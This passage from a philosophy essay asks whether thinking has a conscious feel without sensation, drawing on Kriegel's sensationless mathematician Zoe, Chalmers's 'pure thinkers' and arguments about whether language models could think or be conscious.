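3. You lose the ability to feel pain and temperature. You have no aches or chills at the moment, so you notice no change.
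4. Touch and the remaining bodily senses go last. You can no longer tell whether you are sitting or standing, which way is down, or where your body ends.

Clark thinks you are bound to notice the last stage. You might then describe yourself as feeling disembodied, but you would feel nothing at all. He still finds it conceivable that you would go on thinking, and you might even solve the problem, though you could not tell anyone the answer. He concludes that sentience, the capacity for sensation, is an important part of consciousness but only a part. He finds the prospect ghastly, and suspects that a person might choose to feel some pain rather than nothing.

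Clark's example removes the senses but doesn't mention imagination. People who go blind can often still picture things, and people who go deaf can still run through a sentence in their heads. The thinker in the chair may be doing both, and conservatives count mental pictures and silent speech as sensory. They can therefore agree that you would still be conscious but say that your experience would consist of these pictures and silent speech. If Clark removed these too, it would be much less obvious that any experience remained.

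### A mathematician who feels nothing

In a 2015 book, Uriah Kriegel imagines a person who has no sensations. According to Chudnoff's *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology*, Kriegel starts with a woman whose visual cortex works so badly that she can't see or visualise anything. He then imagines someone who lacks all five senses in this way, someone who cannot feel pleasure or pain, and someone who has no emotions. Each of these people seems imaginable, so he combines them into one person, Zoe. He adds that Zoe is a mathematical genius who spends her days working out arithmetic and elementary geometry for herself.

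Zoe can still process information from her senses and relate it to her needs and actions, according to the review of Kriegel's *The Varieties of Consciousness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. She is a little like TN, the stroke patient who can walk round obstacles without visual sensations, except that she lacks every other kind of sensation as well.

In Chudnoff's example, Zoe wants to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. She knows that if there were only finitely many, she could list them all, but she is stuck. Suddenly she sees that she can multiply all the primes on the list together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must be either a new prime or divisible by one not on the list. Kriegel holds that being stuck and seeing the answer are different experiences for Zoe. Since she has no images, inner speech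 or emotions, the difference cannot be sensory. He concludes that thinking has a feel that could exist with no sensation at all. Liberals need only the weaker claim that thinking adds something to the sensations that accompany it.

Pautz says he cannot imagine such a life. He suspects that people who try will imagine seeing blackness and saying to themselves that nothing much is happening, both of which are sensory. Kriegel answers that he can imagine Zoe's inner life as if it were his own. But he says that she lives in a "darkened world" and "avoids boredom" by doing mathematics, which suggests that Pautz has a point. Someone with no visual experience does not see darkness, any more than we see darkness behind our heads, and someone with no emotions cannot be bored. These may be only careless phrases, but they show how easily sensations and feelings get included in a description of a life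 without them.

Chudnoff thinks Pautz's objection is not decisive, because Pautz considers only attempts that use sensory images. If there are non-sensory experiences, we should not expect to imagine them by forming pictures or sounds. Chudnoff instead objects that Kriegel describes what Zoe lacks and what she does, but does not say that she has any experience. A conservative can therefore accept the whole description and say that Zoe is a zombie who is good at mathematics. When she finds the proof, her brain may work faster or use more neurons, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests, without this being like anything for her. If Kriegel adds that she has experiences, the conservative can reply that they can no longer imagine her.

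Kriegel argues that Zoe's insight is an experience. He holds that a state has phenomenal character if it gives a rational person the impression of an explanatory gap, and he finds it natural to be deeply puzzled about how her insight could be nothing but the activity of neurons. Chudnoff replies that we usually notice what a state is like first and are puzzled as a result, so the puzzlement is not independent evidence that the state is like anything. It is also hard to see how activity in a brain could be *about* prime numbers, whether or not it has any feel. Sceptics can say that this is what puzzles us about Zoe's insight, and many of them expect science to explain it without mentioning experience.

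### Whether a thought can occur by itself

Jesse Prinz argues that human thoughts never occur alone. In *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), he says he can look at an ultramarine sky and imagine that colour filling his whole view, with no other experience. But it does not seem possible to him to think that the economy is in decline without any words or other images. He asks why, if thoughts have their own qualities, we cannot isolate them as we can colours.

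This test is too strict, because pitch and unpleasantness both have a feel, though neither seems to occur alone. Prinz also asks why people talk to themselves silently if they are directly conscious of their thoughts. He suspects that thinking is unconscious and that we become aware of it by putting it into words. He may be right, but words could also help us keep track of thoughts we are already conscious of, just as writing down a long sum helps us keep track of numbers we are conscious of.

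In *Varieties of Cognitive Phenomenology*, Voltolini (2016) worries that Zoe may be conceivable without being possible, and offers a more realistic case. Vita, an insomniac, covers her eyes, lies comfortably under a soft blanket and plays a radio that repeats the same sounds. Her sensations hardly change and she is not anxious, but she cannot fall asleep because she cannot stop thinking. Voltolini argues that her conscious thoughts must be what keeps her experience going, since her sensations are not.

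A conservative will suggest that Vita is picturing things or talking to herself. Voltolini answers that she counts geometrical figures, and that no mental picture distinguishes a circle from a figure with a thousand sides. In case she tells the figures apart by their names, the example can be changed so that she repeats "Dionysius is Greek", meaning first one ruler of Syracuse and then his son of the same name. Her thought changes while the words and her picture of an ancient Greek stay the same.

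Voltolini then argues that if images and words merely accompany Vita's thoughts, she could have had the same thoughts with no sensations at all, as Zoe does. This does not follow, because Vita's thoughts might need some image or words without needing any in particular, just as a story can be told in writing or in speech but needs some medium. Her unchanging sensations may also be enough to make her state an experience, even if something else keeps her from sleeping. Voltolini himself makes an exception for understanding a sentence, which he thinks depends on hearing or reading it.

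### Minds that have never sensed anything

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) says that Kriegel supposes Zoe had sensations in the past. Chalmers instead imagines "pure thinkers", beings that can think but have never been able to sense anything, including their own bodies, and have no mental images. The philosopher Avicenna described an early version of the idea in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought this man would know that he existed without knowing that he had a body. The man is not quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

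Chalmers knows of no human who can think without ever having been able to sense, and thinks a baby born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think. He therefore imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and he takes that as a reason to believe it is possible unless someone finds a hidden obstacle. One possible obstacle is that all human concepts have a sensory basis, as Prinz has argued. Chalmers finds this plausible for the concept of red but not for the concept of two. Even if it were true of humans, he says, it would not show that other kinds of mind must be the same.

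A pure thinker could also think "I think, therefore I am", and wonder whether something other than itself causes its thoughts. But it could not fully grasp concepts like red, painful and loud. At best it would understand red as Mary does in her black-and-white room. Chalmers says much the same of concepts tied to bodily action, such as walking. A pure thinker would probably have a poor grasp of what a chair is, since chairs are for sitting on, and it could not see one. So even if its thoughts had a feel, this would not show that recognising a chair has a feel too.

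The philosopher Catherine Wilson writes that souls without bodies would be "almost nothing", capable at most of thought without images and a kind of intellectual memory. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he thinks it would be more than almost nothing. He supposes that pure thinkers are conscious and that there is something it is like for them to reason.

A conservative cannot attribute this to leftover images or inner speech, because pure thinkers have neither, but they can say that a pure thinker thinks without any experience. Chalmers is sympathetic to Kriegel's conclusion, but he admits in a note that pure thinkers could exist even if all experience is sensory, as long as a being with no experience can think. His main argument is therefore about whether thought requires sensation, not whether consciousness does.

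### Why this would not make thought the best example

If Kriegel is right that Zoe's insights feel like something, then some possible experiences do not depend on sensation, and conservatives are wrong. But it would not follow that thinking is the best example of the hard problem. We could ask why Zoe's insight is accompanied by experience, as we can about a burn, but we would first have to persuade people that the insight feels like anything. Showing that thought is a better example, or even a useful additional one, requires a further argument. Saad offers one when he argues that the feel of understanding causes difficulties for physicalists that the feel of red does not.

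Zoe would also not show where a theory of human consciousness should begin. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but someone who wants to know how sparrows fly still has to study flapping. Solms could accept that Zoe is possible and maintain that human consciousness depends on affect. Unlike the story of an imaginary mathematician, the behaviour of children born without most of the cortex bears on that claim. Researchers also have no people like Zoe to study, and in everyone else they cannot easily separate the feel of a thought from the sensations that accompany it.

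Clark accepts that thought without sensation is conceivable and raises its own puzzles, but he devotes his book to sensation. He jokes that philosophers introduce the mystery of consciousness with a drum roll, followed by a vivid colour or a wretched pain. He thinks consciousness includes more than sensation, but for him the central problem is how a material nervous system could produce sensation.

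Prinz gives a practical reason for hoping that thoughts have no feel of their own. In the National Humanities Center essay, he argues that perceptions become conscious when we attend to them, and that we cannot attend to thoughts until we turn them into words, images or emotions. If thoughts were also conscious in themselves, scientists might need a second theory to explain how. That inconvenience is not evidence that thoughts lack a feel. But Prinz's argument does suggest that, if liberals are right, a theory based on either thought or pain might explain little about the other.

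### Language models

Chalmers discusses pure thinkers partly to answer the argument that language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, cannot think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He replies that if pure thinkers are possible, thought does not require senses. A system that also exchanged text with people could learn about Barack Obama or water from what they wrote, though it would still only partly understand "red". Chalmers does not claim that language models think, and he says other objections, such as that they are not conscious, need separate answers. Some models also process images and sound, but he leaves open whether this could give them sensory experience.

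A pure thinker might have no experience, so a language model could think without being conscious. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, makes the stronger claim that thinking has a feel that does not depend on sensory experience. He infers that consciousness does not require sensory processing, which would remove one reason for denying that an AI system without a body could be conscious. His argument depends on Kriegel's claim that Zoe's insights are experiences, so anyone who doubts that claim will doubt the argument too.

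Humphrey takes the opposite view in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 311*. He reserves the word "sentience" for sensory consciousness, such as the feel of red or of a bee sting. He says we are conscious of our thoughts and memories in a wider sense, because we know we have them, but they lack this kind of feel and do not matter to us in the same way. In his view, a machine that was conscious only in the wider sense might be interesting to deal with but would not need rights. He may be right about rights even if thoughts do have a feel of their own. Because Zoe cannot suffer or enjoy anything, a liberal could agree that she has a weaker claim to protection than a creature in pain and still believe that there is something it is like to be her.
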